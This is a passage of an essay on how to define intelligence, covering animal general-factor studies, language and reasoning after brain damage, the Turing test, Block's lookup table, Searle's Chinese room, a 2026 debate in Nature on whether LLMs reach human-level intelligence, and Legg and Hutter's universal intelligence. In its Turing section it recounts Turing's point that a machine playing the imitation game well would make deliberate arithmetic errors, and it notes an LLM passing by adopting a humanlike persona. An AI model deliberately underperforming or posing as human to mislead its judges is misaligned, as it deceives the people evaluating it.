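The evidence from primates is thinner. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues tested only 22 cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, on 11 tasks and reported a general factor (*General Intelligence in Another Primate*, 2009). The best evidence in apes comes from William Hopkins and colleagues, who in 2014 gave 13 tasks to 99 chimpanzees and found a general factor. They estimated that genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in this factor, and they found similar results when they retested 86 of the animals two years later.

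Even this result depends on the method of analysis. Analysts often "rotate" factors, redrawing them so that each test is associated mainly with one. The Hopkins data appear to contain a general factor before rotation but not after. Gould made the same point about human tests, where the samples are much larger.

The most common criticism of the field is that its samples are small. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* notes that such studies in wild animals typically involve fewer than 20 animals, and that in one of them 12 of the 15 correlations between tasks were below 0.25. One study of bowerbirds reported a factor that accounted for 44% of the variation in six tasks, but it had only 11 birds, and chance would often produce a leading component nearly that large.

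*How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020) argues that misapplying these methods can mislead researchers, and examines the simple correlations between tasks instead. These were significantly positive in all four mammal species it covered and in five of seven bird species. So the positive manifold probably isn't unique to humans, though it is weaker and less reliable in other animals.

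Motivation is harder to rule out. In marmosets and related monkeys, females often solve problems better than males, but they are also more motivated by food, while males spend more time keeping watch. When researchers accounted for attention to the test, males did no worse. Hunger and unease about new objects can similarly affect a single day's scores, as *Individual differences in sociocognitive traits in semi‐free‐ranging rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* points out. Testing the same animals repeatedly helps. In *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023) did this with great apes on five tasks and found lasting differences between individuals.

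Researchers have also compared whole species, using a factor usually written *G* to distinguish it from *g*, the factor within a species. In 2011 Simon Reader and colleagues collected reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and extracting hard-to-reach food in 62 primate species. One factor accounted for 65% of the differences between species. Earlier, Robert Deaner and colleagues had combined results from nine kinds of laboratory experiment on 24 groups of primates, and great apes performed best. In both studies the factor correlated with brain size.

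David Shuker and colleagues, replying to Burkart and colleagues, suggest several ways a general factor could appear without general intelligence. Species that live in large groups give observers more animals to watch, so observers report more of every kind of behavior. Sharp depth vision and nimble hands improve scores on many tests. Support for the factor is also weaker in studies that pool the scores of individual animals from several species instead of comparing species averages. *A Modular Mind?* reanalyzed data on 17 tasks and 99 animals from seven primate species and found no general factor.

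Burkart and colleagues reply that individual scores are noisier than species averages, and that the species in that study, four of them great apes, were too alike. They may be right, but if we take positive results as evidence for *G* and treat negative ones as noise, it is hard to see what result could count against it.

### Who designs the tests?

The psychologist Robert Sternberg objects on a more basic level that the review ranks animals by human folk ideas of cleverness, when it should measure how well they find food, build shelter and avoid predators. He found in his own research that Yup'ik children in Alaska could travel between villages across frozen tundra with no obvious landmarks, but their teachers thought them stupid because they did badly at school.

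This is a fair warning about any one test, but success at staying alive is too broad a definition of intelligence. A digger wasp measures its burrow before putting in a larva and some prey, and if anything interrupts it, it has to restart the sequence. The wasp is well adapted, and its behaviour could pass for planning until someone disturbs it. It lacks flexibility, which researchers could discover only by giving it a problem that its ancestors hadn't faced.

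Locurto also points out that although human *g* predicts how people fare in life, researchers have hardly begun to show that animal *g* predicts anything outside the laboratory. The few results conflict. Males with higher scores mated more in one group of bowerbirds but not in another. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports that in one wild bird species, higher general scores went with fewer successful fledglings.

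### Apes and toddlers on the same tasks

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do.

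On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both succeeded about 68% of the time, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74% and the apes about half that. Greater general intelligence should have put the children ahead of both apes on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the human advantage begins with skills for learning from other people, which children then use to learn everything else.

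Christophe Boesch, who studies wild chimpanzees, objected that the conditions were unequal. The children dealt with an adult of their own species and had a parent close by, while the apes dealt with a member of another species through a barrier. These differences could easily have lowered the apes' social scores without affecting their physical scores. The chimpanzees also averaged ten years old, so the study compares children near the start of their development with apes much further along in theirs. It doesn't show that human adults and chimpanzees are equally good at physical problems.

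Herrmann and colleagues later looked for a general factor, *g*, in the same data. They found two factors in the chimpanzees, three in the children and no *g* in either group. Since researchers do find *g* in people using other tests, the failure to find it with these tasks is only weak evidence that chimpanzees lack it.

The tasks may also be too blunt to show differences between species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are far smaller than an ape's, and the results were largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports the same for ravens on a similar battery. Alternatively, all these animals may have much the same abilities.

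### Crows that raise the water

Ravens are corvids, members of the crow family. A single corvid experiment described in detail is more informative than an average over many tasks. The ancestors of birds and mammals diverged about 300 million years ago. Birds lack the layered cortex of mammals, but one region of their forebrain seems to function like the mammalian prefrontal cortex.

In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops stones into a jug to raise the water. In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement by New Caledonian Crows* (2014), Sarah Jelbert and colleagues floated food out of reach in a tube and let crows that had already learned to drop stones choose what to do.

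| Choice | What worked | Crows' result |
|---|---|---|
| Tube of water or tube of sand | Water | Passed |
| Sinking or floating objects | Sinking | Passed |
| Solid or hollow objects | Solid | Passed |
| High or low water level | High | Passed |
| Wide or narrow tube | Narrow | Failed |
| Two tubes, one with a hidden link to the food | The linked tube | Failed |

The crows' choices count against two simpler explanations. A crow that had only learned to drop stones into tubes would have used the tube of sand as often as the tube of water. A crow that liked heavy objects would have passed the tests that offered a choice of objects, but would have had no reason to prefer the tube with the higher water level.

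The hardest explanation to rule out is feedback. Each stone brings the food a little closer, so a crow could repeat whatever worked last time without understanding why it worked. To check for this, one test used two tubes with a hidden link between them. Dropping a stone into one tube raised the food in the other, so a correct choice brought the same reward as before, but the crows could not see how the stone moved the food. They failed this test, which suggests that they needed more than the sight of approaching food.

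In *'Aesop's fable' experiments demonstrate trial-and-error learning in birds, but no causal understanding*, Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind (2017) pooled results from several such studies and found that birds tend to begin near chance and improve with practice. A bird that understood displacement should do well from the first trial. This finding and the earlier one can both be true if crows learn by trial and error but learn faster when the connection looks physically plausible. That would be flexible problem solving, but well short of working out the answer in advance.

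Octopuses are even more distant from humans. They live alone and die young, so they can learn almost nothing from one another, yet they use tools and recognise individual people. Such abilities do not necessarily occur together. In grackles and New Caledonian crows, flexibility was unrelated to innovation, problem-solving ability or problem-solving speed.

### Reasoning after the loss of language

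Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but Numerate*, studied three men with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. The men had extensive damage to the left side of the brain and severe difficulty with grammar. They had trouble telling who did what to whom in a sentence like "the lion chased the man", where only word order shows this. But they could still do arithmetic, including sums with brackets and those in which order matters, such as subtraction.

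Arithmetic was a good test because it has a kind of grammar. Reversing 9 − 4 changes its value, much as reversing the sentence about the lion changes its meaning, and brackets nest one expression inside another as sentences nest clauses. If the brain used the same mechanisms for language and arithmetic, the men should have lost both. In an earlier study, Varley and Michael Siegal (2000) had described a man with severe aphasia who could reason about causes and understand that another person might hold a false belief.

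There are very few such people, but one clear case is enough to show that an adult can reason soundly with severely impaired grammar. Many people with aphasia do reason badly, as expected, since a large stroke rarely damages only one system.

Scans of healthy brains fit this. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson (2024) review the evidence in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. Researchers locate a person's language areas by finding which parts of the brain respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. Those areas hardly respond when the same person does sums, logic problems or memory tasks. Fedorenko and colleagues also point to people with certain genetic conditions who speak fluently but have serious difficulty with reasoning.

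A different set of areas, in the frontal and parietal lobes, becomes more active when almost any task gets harder. Neuroscientists call it the multiple-demand network. A region can be active during a task without being necessary for it, so Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues (2018) studied patients with brain damage. In *Fluid intelligence is supported by the multiple-demand system not the language system*, they measured how much of each network 80 patients had lost. More damage to the multiple-demand network predicted a greater loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to work out new problems. Damage to the language areas did not predict this loss, but only damage to those areas predicted trouble producing words on demand.

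This is good evidence that human intelligence can work without language, but not that intelligence can work without human-style reasoning, let alone without any reasoning. The men with aphasia were still doing sums they had learned the way other people do, and patients with damage to the multiple-demand network lost the ability to solve new problems, which is reasoning by most definitions. The animal evidence is more relevant to whether intelligence can exist without human-style reasoning, but its clearest cases involve fairly simple learning.

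### Does language shape thought anyway?

Another lesion study, Juliana Baldo and colleagues' *Is relational reasoning dependent on language?* (2010), conflicts with Woolgar's. Stroke patients were given abstract pattern puzzles with no words. Those with damage to language regions in the left temporal lobe did worse on the puzzles that required them to relate several features at once. One explanation is that people often talk themselves through a hard puzzle, in which case language would help with the reasoning but not do it.

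Others argue that language matters most while a mind is developing. Deaf people in Nicaragua began creating a new sign language in the late 1970s, and its earliest users had few signs for thinking or believing. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) found that these adults did worse than younger signers at predicting what a person with a false belief would do. They improved when they later learned more of these signs.

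Number words seem to help in a similar way. The Pirahã, an Amazonian people, have no words for exact numbers. In *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Michael Frank, Daniel Everett, Fedorenko and Gibson found that Pirahã adults could lay out exactly as many objects as they saw in front of them, but made mistakes when they had to remember the amount. This is compatible with the later argument by Fedorenko, Gibson and a third scientist that language is mainly for communication, because number words can help people remember a quantity even if the brain calculates outside the language areas. Varley's patients had used number words for decades before they lost their grammar, so we can learn little from their arithmetic about what a person who had never had a language could do.

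## Must a system reason as people do to be intelligent?

Studies of animals and of people with aphasia can't settle whether intelligence requires human-style reasoning, because people disagree about what would count as intelligence in something very unlike a person. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about this since 1950, largely through thought experiments. Some hold that the right behaviour is enough for a system to be intelligent. Others think the process behind the behaviour matters but need not be human. Others think intelligence requires something close to a human mind or body.

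The question is difficult partly because some of the arguments are about understanding or consciousness rather than intelligence. A system might solve hard problems (intelligence) without grasping what its words mean (understanding) or feeling anything (consciousness). An argument that a machine lacks one of these doesn't automatically show that it lacks the others.

### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing made the classic case for judging intelligence by behaviour in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed a game in its place. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess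 wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the modern Turing test, the interrogator usually tries to tell a machine from a person.

Typing hides looks and voice, and the questions can be about poetry, chess or almost anything else. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives an answer that is off by 100. Turing doesn't comment on the mistake, but later explains that a machine playing the game well would make deliberate arithmetic errors, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

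Turing conceded that his imitation game was hard on machines. A man pretending to be a machine would be given away at once by his slow arithmetic, and a machine that could think might also fail if its thinking was "very different from what a man does". But he saw no need to worry about this if a machine could pass anyway, so he treated passing as sufficient but not necessary for thinking. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) expects AI to differ from people in this way, being superhuman at some things, worse than people at others, and prone to errors that few people would make. Such a system could pass only by hiding these differences.

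Turing's argument is about thinking, and he kept consciousness out of it. Professor Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet out of emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that anyone else thinks, and that we politely assume they do. Examiners already question students in person to find out whether they understand something or have learned it by rote. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss a machine that could defend its choice of words in a sonnet under that kind of questioning. He accepted that consciousness was mysterious but didn't think anyone had to solve the mystery before deciding whether a machine can think.

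Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. The prediction came true somewhat late. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), interrogators conversed for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time. When the LLM GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time. Another LLM, LLaMa-3.1, was taken for the human 56% of the time with the same instructions.

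The two comparison systems did much worse, at 23% for ELIZA and 21% for the LLM GPT-4o. ELIZA is a program from the 1960s that imitates a psychiatrist by looking for keywords and returning stock replies. If a user mentions being afraid of their father, for example, it might return a question about what else comes to mind when they think of him. GPT-4o can do many things that ELIZA can't, yet it did no better, so success in the test evidently depends on something besides intelligence. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported an earlier experiment in which style and social manner played a larger part in passing than intelligence in the traditional sense. Real people in that experiment convinced their interrogators only 67% of the time.

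### Block's lookup table

Gullible judges are a practical problem that a defender of Turing could solve by choosing better ones. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block granted for the sake of argument that we could define a "sensible" reply without relying on any judge, and that a machine could reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type. He then described a machine that does this and still isn't intelligent.

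People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Imagine that an enormous team of programmers writes out every one in which one party's remarks make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues until the hour is up.

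In Block's view the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who can play brilliant games this way without being brilliant himself. A team could in principle program a robot like the machine, by listing a response to every sequence of inputs, because eyes and ears can distinguish only a limited number of inputs in a given time.

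Turing had considered a primitive version of Block's machine. He contrasted a machine that could answer questions about its sonnet with an "easy contrivance" that plays a recording of someone reading one. He assumed that questioning would expose the recording. Block's machine in effect stores so many recordings that no question can expose it.

Block calls his conclusion "psychologism", the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), many courses in the philosophy of AI begin from this position.

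How much Block's example proves depends on what one means by intelligence. Block means having thought or reason, not being conscious or being smarter than someone else. If general intelligence is just competence at many tasks, the machine has plenty of it, at least for tasks people can do by typing. It would even seem to learn a new card game during the hour, because the programmers would have written out conversations in which Aunt Bertha learns one. But the machine itself would have learned nothing, and Chollet's point about chess programs applies to it too.

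Block's argument allows that a machine could be intelligent without thinking as we do, though people often take it to show the opposite. He asks us to imagine Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work on different principles, as if an engineer had made a different choice at every stage of the design. Perhaps we reason directly in ordinary sentences, while they first translate everything into a logical notation. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent. His argument rules out one kind of process as a basis for intelligence and leaves open how many other kinds would qualify.

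It also doesn't matter that people built the machine. Block says that the same lookup table would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. And if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, as a child's is despite her parents' efforts. He admits that he can't specify what the table lacks, but he calls it "richness" of processing and suggests that it has something to do with applying general principles. This is enough for his purposes, because one clear counterexample can refute a definition even if nobody has a better one. But it gives us little help in deciding whether a real machine is intelligent.

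### A table too big to build

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Block quotes the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Suppose that only 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. There are then (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

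*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) turns this objection into a measure. It gives a lookup table with *m* entries of *b* bits each an "intelligence density" of

log₂ *m*/(*mb*)

The top of the fraction grows slowly as the table covers more cases, while the bottom grows in proportion to the number of entries. A multiplication table up to 12 × 12 has 144 entries of 8 bits, so its density is 7.17/1,152, or about 0.006. A table covering every possible 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words would have 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. This result matches Block's conclusion that the table isn't intelligent, and for a similar reason, since two systems that give identical answers can get very different scores depending on how they produce them.

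Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, not buildable. If intelligence is nothing more than the capacity to reply sensibly, then nothing could have that capacity without being intelligent, even in a universe with far more storage than ours. He adds that a more modest machine might be feasible. It could use Basic English, which has 850 words, and store the shared beginnings of conversations only once. It could also use tricks like ELIZA's, since real people get bored, misread questions and wander off the subject.

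These savings don't go far enough. A hundred words drawn from a vocabulary of 850 can still form about 10²⁹³ sequences, and although most of them are nonsense, the number that make sense is still far too big to store. Block himself accepts that such tricks only postpone the explosion. (Critics also complain that his machine fails when its hour runs out. He replies that people can't go on forever either.)

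I think both sides are right, because they are answering different questions. Good behaviour fails as a definition of intelligence, whatever the size of the table, but it does much better as evidence of intelligence. If a machine that fits in a building replies sensibly to a huge range of questions that nobody prepared it for, it can't be doing so purely by lookup and must have some method that needs less storage. We can't tell from the behaviour alone what that method is, or whether it resembles ours. LLMs do store some particular answers, but *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the lookup-table view of them is highly implausible in the cases it examines.

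### Symbols and search

Another way to exclude the table is to add a condition to the definition. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which every extra step multiplies the work. A machine would then count as intelligent only if it both replied sensibly and avoided the explosion.

Block points out that this concedes his main claim, since it is a condition on what happens inside the system. He also finds the condition unclear. A cleverly compressed table might meet it if postponing the explosion is enough, and people might fail it if a system has to avoid the explosion altogether. He then imagines a computer that predicts your behaviour by calculating the path of every particle in your body. The computer avoids the explosion, but Block suspects that it wouldn't be thinking. This example is much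 less convincing than the table, because the calculation would track every step of your reasoning. Block acknowledges that his case here is incomplete.

Newell and Simon made a more specific proposal about what the right process is. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they define a physical symbol system as one that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and can arrange them into larger expressions. It also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression stands for an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. An expression can also stand for a process, which the system can then carry out. Ordinary computers fit this description closely.

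Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any such system, if large enough, could be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent will turn out on analysis to be such a system. They define general intelligent action as behaviour of the same scope as a person's, suited to the system's goals and adapted to its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

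This puts Newell and Simon between Turing and those who insist that intelligence requires a human mind. They thought that we can recognise intelligence by its effects, whatever produces them, and that research would then reveal a common kind of underlying process. They compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which led doctors to look for a particular kind of cause, and they said that evidence could prove it wrong. The hypothesis does not cover consciousness, and it does not require the symbols to be ones that people use.

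Neural networks have made the physical symbol system hypothesis harder to test. Nobody writes an LLM's knowledge into it as expressions that stand for things. If LLMs are generally intelligent and contain no such expressions, the claim that symbols are necessary is false. A defender could answer that LLMs run on ordinary computers, which are physical symbol systems. But then any program would confirm the hypothesis, which would make it nearly trivial, whereas Newell and Simon described it as a specific claim about how intelligent systems are organised.

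### Know-how and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI research in the 1960s, thought that a system of symbols and rules would miss most of what makes people intelligent. A strong chess player starts to calculate only after something about one corner of the board draws her attention, and she doesn't examine thousands of positions. A good driver can't list the rules she follows, and if she tried, she would need more rules for when each one applies. Dreyfus argued more generally that knowing *how* to do something doesn't reduce to knowing a set of facts.

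He traced much of this know-how to the body. People recognise chairs of all shapes because they get tired and know what sitting is like. If our knees bent backwards like a flamingo's, different objects would be chairs. Having a body with needs also makes some things matter more than others, so people usually notice what is relevant without searching for it.

Turing had already answered part of this. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every situation. A driver may know to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but not what to do if both come on together. Turing argued that people could still be machines, because laws of nature might govern their behaviour even if no rulebook does. Dreyfus could accept this and still doubt that programmers could capture human skill in explicit rules on a digital computer. He expected real progress to need a very different kind of machine,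 for which the brain was the only known model.

Dreyfus's argument has held up well as a criticism of hand-written rules. It applies less clearly to neural networks, which learn skills from examples, often without anyone being able to state the rules. Dreyfus later became more sympathetic to networks, but he still doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had similar bodies and needs.

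Some know-how may never appear in the text that LLMs learn from. A contributor to the discussion in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* mentions that LLMs decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. He says this is because LLMs learn from written judgments, while appeal judges often act on reasons they don't write down. If he is right, this shows a gap in what the models have learned, but not that only a creature with a body could fill it.

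Turing didn't think a body was essential. He proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, and cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education needs only some means of two-way communication. Her case is better evidence that no particular sense is essential than that a body isn't. Keller could touch things, move around and find out what happened when she did, and her teacher communicated with her by touch.

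### The Chinese room

Searle's Chinese room argument is about understanding, not intelligence. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He doesn't know that one batch is a story, another contains background information and a third contains questions about the story. The rules tell him which Chinese characters to hand back in response to which others, and he identifies them only by shape. He becomes so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, which he does understand. He concludes that following a program can't be enough for understanding, because he follows one and understands no Chinese.

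The argument reaches further than Block's, which rules out a single crude process. Searle lets the man follow any program you like, however sophisticated.

A common response, the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, the paper and the stored characters, and that this whole system does understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese, so Searle concludes that nothing in him would, including the system.

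That last step is doubtful. A laptop that can't run an old console game directly can run an emulator that runs it, so a system inside a machine may be able to do something that the machine can't do directly. Similarly, the man might host a system that understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle finds this absurd, and objects that we would then have to say that stomachs understand too, since they also process information in some sense. He is right that the reply gives no positive reason to believe that the system understands. But his argument was supposed to prove that the system doesn't understand, and it fails to do so.

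According to the robot reply, the program lacks a connection to the world. If a computer inside a robot received pictures from a camera and moved the robot's arms, its symbols would be about something. Searle responds by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. This answers anyone who thinks a camera and motors would teach the man himself Chinese, but it only repeats the original disagreement with those who accept the systems reply.

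Searle doesn't require human-style reasoning either. He considers a program that simulates every nerve impulse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and imagines a man carrying it out with water pipes and valves. The pattern of activity would be the same as in the speaker's brain, but Searle denies that there would be any understanding. Yet he allows that Martians might understand things with brains made of very different material. He thinks understanding depends on the physical power to produce mental states, which brains have. On this view, a creature could understand things while reasoning very differently from people, even though a computer that followed human reasoning step by step might not.

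Searle argues that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, so we shouldn't expect a simulation of understanding to understand. This is convincing for rain but less so for arithmetic, because a computer that simulates someone adding two numbers does get the sum. His argument therefore depends on whether understanding is more like rain or more like adding. Intelligence, in the sense of problem solving, seems more like adding, and Searle says little against this. He grants that his adding machine can calculate, and that a system could match human abilities in some area without any mental states.

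### The dispute in *Nature*

These arguments came up again in February 2026, when *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary on LLMs by two philosophers and two other researchers. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes, starting from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, explains that they look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within each. They don't require perfection, mastery of every field or a human way of thinking.

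They sort the evidence into levels. The first is ordinary conversation, for which they cite a Turing test in which GPT-4.5 was judged to be human 73% of the time. (Leon Bergen, one of the four, is not the Bergen who ran that test.) The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving. The third is revolutionary discovery, which they don't require because so few people have achieved it. They judge that the leading LLMs have reached the first two levels. They argue that we decide whether other people understand by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that we should treat machines the same way.

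Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that Block's lookup table immediately refutes the definition of intelligence discussed there. It does, if the definition means that doing the tasks is all there is to intelligence. But its proponents also say that no single test is decisive and that evidence accumulates. This treats behaviour as a sign of intelligence, and the table is a much weaker objection to that view. Maudlin calls the size of the table irrelevant and adds that LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers and still be fairly small. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which he needs to show.

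Maudlin's other objection is better. He argues that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we should use everything else we know. A quick look is enough to identify an apple in a grocery store, but not if you know that someone has been stocking the shelves with good imitations. When a person answers a hard question without help, we know that a human brain produced the answer, and we have reason to think it works much like our own. When a computer answers the question, we know that engineers built it and that it never grew up or went to school. Maudlin says that taking this into account isn't bias, and that he would more readily attribute intelligence to a silicon-based alien that had evolved than to a computer.

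He is right that the same answer can be stronger evidence from one source than from another, because an LLM may have seen the question and its answer in training, and a person usually hasn't. But whether a system evolved or was built in a laboratory is little evidence of whether it looks up its answers or works them out. Maudlin wants the system to do something "appropriately similar" to what we do, but "appropriately" leaves open whether Block's Martians would qualify.

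In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) similarly argues that when a person behaves intelligently, we have no explanation other than intelligence, because we don't fully know how the human mind works. He thinks we do know how LLMs work, since people designed them to predict text, and that this explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. He says that establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

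No machine could meet this standard, because some mechanism produces everything a machine does. Some mechanism presumably produces everything a brain does too, and people would not stop being intelligent if neuroscientists explained it completely. Turing noticed the same habit of thought in 1950, when he remarked that people tend to find the method a machine might use "rather base" once you describe it. Vannacci also overestimates how much we know. Developers train the network to predict text, but *Representation in large language models* points out that describing this task leaves open which procedure the network uses to do it. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities arose.

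Another letter to *Nature*, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, accuses Chen and colleagues of confusing success on particular tasks with general intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, who wrote the letter, argue in a longer blog post, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that general intelligence originally meant flexible competence in new situations, whereas developers can train models for the tests. They also insist that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among pictures they had never seen, but few would infer that pigeons have our concept of a person.

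Quattrociocchi and colleagues' main modern example compares how people and LLMs rate the reliability of news sources. The two often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings. The researchers conclude that the agreement hid a difference in process, and that similar behaviour alone gives no insight into the process that produced it.

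The conclusion about news ratings is reasonable, but the general claim goes too far. The researchers found the difference by looking at more behaviour, namely how confident people and models were and which reasons they gave. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) defends this use of behavioural tests. Unlike the Turing test, they are designed to reveal the process inside, though some of them would still not catch a robot like Block's. In any case, a process that differs from ours might still be an intelligent one. The overconfidence matters because it leads to bad judgments, and it would matter just as much in a person. (Some of the weaknesses listed by Quattrociocchi and colleagues also date from early 2026, and AI's later results in mathematics have overtaken their doubts on that subject.)

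Chen and colleagues argue less convincingly when they move from intelligence to understanding. Critics say that LLMs lack a model of the world, which real understanding requires. Chen and colleagues reply that having such a model takes only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different. Another commenter on Daily Nous, Ali Hasan, observes that this reply conflicts with the Chinese room argument and that they don't address it. With good enough rules, Searle could say in Chinese what the customer would have done if the hamburger had not been burnt. That might well show intelligence, but Searle would say it showed no understanding, and Chen and colleagues need a separate argument to prove him wrong.

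They also reject the idea that intelligence needs a body, calling it an anthropocentric bias. We would consider an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, they argue, and nobody thought the physicist Stephen Hawking less intelligent because he could hardly move. Will Conner objects that Hawking did have a body, and that people who stress embodiment seldom insist on a human one. Many of them call some molluscs intelligent. They care whether a system can adapt to feedback from its surroundings, and a radio alien could have learned that way before it contacted us.

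Daniel Story noticed a more basic problem. Chen and colleagues define AGI by the cognitive tasks that people can do, and some of those involve controlling a body. A disembodied alien might be very intelligent, but it wouldn't have AGI by their definition. If human abilities are the standard, it is odd to call it anthropocentric to point out one that a machine lacks. Chen and colleagues could answer that moving about isn't a cognitive task, or that their definition requires only "almost all" of the tasks. Either answer might be fair, but both require deciding which human abilities count, and they can't settle that just by looking at what people can do.

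## Can intelligence be defined without reference to people?

Some computer scientists have tried to avoid choosing among human abilities by defining intelligence mathematically, so that one definition covers a person, a fly and a chess engine. The best-known definition of this kind is in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They sum up the many definitions they had collected by saying that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then express each part of that sentence mathematically.

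### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. People train dogs in much the same way, because a dog can't follow an explanation of the task. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar whenever it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

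An agent's score combines its results in every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all environments *μ*

Here *π* is the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in environment *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

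The same idea of complexity applies to any string of symbols. A string of a trillion zeros is simple because a short loop can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses is almost certainly complex because no program much shorter than the record would reproduce it.

Legg and Hutter weight simple environments heavily because they think intelligent reasoning requires Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the first four numbers just as well, but gives 58 for the fifth. Their weighting favours agents that expect simple patterns.

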